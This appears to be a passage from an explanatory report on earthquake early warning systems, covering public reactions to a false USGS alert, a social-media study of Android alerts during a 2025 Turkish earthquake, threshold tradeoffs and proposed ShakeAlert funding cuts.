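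Reactions to the recent American alerts have been mixed. Six days after the false alert, members of Congress wrote to USGS that the alert had confused emergency managers and the public, and asked how the system determines when to send alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025)). In June, an overestimated magnitude extended the Mendocino warning as far as Reno, where the director of Nevada's seismological laboratory said she would rather have an unnecessary alert than miss one that mattered (Palma (2026), in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Seismologists are probably more tolerant of such errors than most people woken by an alert.

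*Leveraging LLMs and Social Media to Understand User Perception* (2026) offers some evidence of the benefits of Android alerts during the magnitude 6.2 Marmara earthquake in Turkey in April 2025. The alerts reached millions of users, with over a minute of warning before the strongest shaking. The study uses public social media posts to assess how users responded, but people who post about an alert may differ from those who take cover and say nothing. To measure alert fatigue, researchers would need to follow the same people through several alerts, real and false, and record whether they took cover each time.

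Changing a threshold generally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas more stations could reduce both. McGuire and colleagues link several inflated magnitudes to early estimates from too few or badly placed stations, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a performance review recommended more sensors to reduce missed earthquakes. USGS and the University of Nevada, Reno, plan to extend ShakeAlert to Nevada, which would require more stations. The proposed federal budget for 2027 would cut ShakeAlert's funding by $25.2 million, nearly as much as the $28.6 million Congress specified for earthquake early warning in 2024. A House bill would keep the funding, but Congress had not decided by late November (KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026)).
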